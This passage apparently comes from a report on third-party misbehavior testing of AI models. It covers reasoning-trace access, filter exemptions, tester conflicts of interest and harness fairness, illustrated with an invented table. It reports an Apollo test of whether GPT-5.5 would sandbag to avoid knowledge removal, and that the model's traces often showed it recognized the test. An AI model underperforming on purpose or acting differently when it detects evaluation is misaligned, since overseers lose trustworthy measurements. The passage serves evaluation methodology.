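Access to reasoning traces can change how testers interpret a result. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have used such access in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with none in the control versions. Testers who saw only the answers would have missed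 the main reason to doubt the result.

Only the developer can exempt a tester from filters, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for each other in 2025. Testers learn the most by running the same prompts with filters on and off. To compare developers, they need the same exemption from each. If one developer switches off all its filters and another relaxes only some, the first developer's model may look worse because that developer cooperated more.

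Testers who depend on developers for access also have a conflict of interest, because a company can withdraw access if it dislikes their results. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. For a comparison, that disclosure should list what each developer provided and any requests it refused.

### Are identical settings unfair?

Developers can object that identical settings are unfair because they train their models for different conditions. MiniMax built M2 to reread its earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests the model in a condition it was not designed for. The International Network accepts a version of this argument for capability tests. It warns that results from a prompt that works badly on a model are weak evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one.

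The objection is weaker for misbehavior when customers use the setting. If thousands of developers run M2 in software that discards its reasoning, its misbehavior there affects real people, even if MiniMax never intended that use. The objection is strongest when the setting breaks the model, for instance when tool calls fail or the model has no room left to answer. The resulting rate is almost useless for judging the model's tendencies, and it may be misleadingly low.

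Testers can deal with broken settings by including a set of simple, harmless tasks in every cell and counting a model's misbehavior rate there only if it completes, say, at least 90% of them. They should preregister this rule, meaning fix it before they see any results, so that nobody can exclude a cell because its rate is embarrassing.

If a setting works for both models but suits one better, the tester can run each model in both developers' recommended setups. The rates below are invented.

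| Setup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by A's developer | 4% | 7% |
| Recommended by B's developer | 9% | 6% |

Each model does better than its rival in its own developer's setup. The objection is correct in this case, because a test that used only one setup would have favored the model designed for it. Testing each model in its own setup gives 4% for A and 6% for B. This result is useful to customers who follow the developers' recommendations, but it doesn't show that A is generally safer.

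If A's rate in the second setup were 5% instead of 9%, A would misbehave less than B even under the conditions B's developer chose, and B's developer could no longer blame the settings for the ranking. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Anthropic's DISH add-on but ran each model only in its own developer's harness. Running the same models in each other's harnesses would show whether the objection applies to their results.
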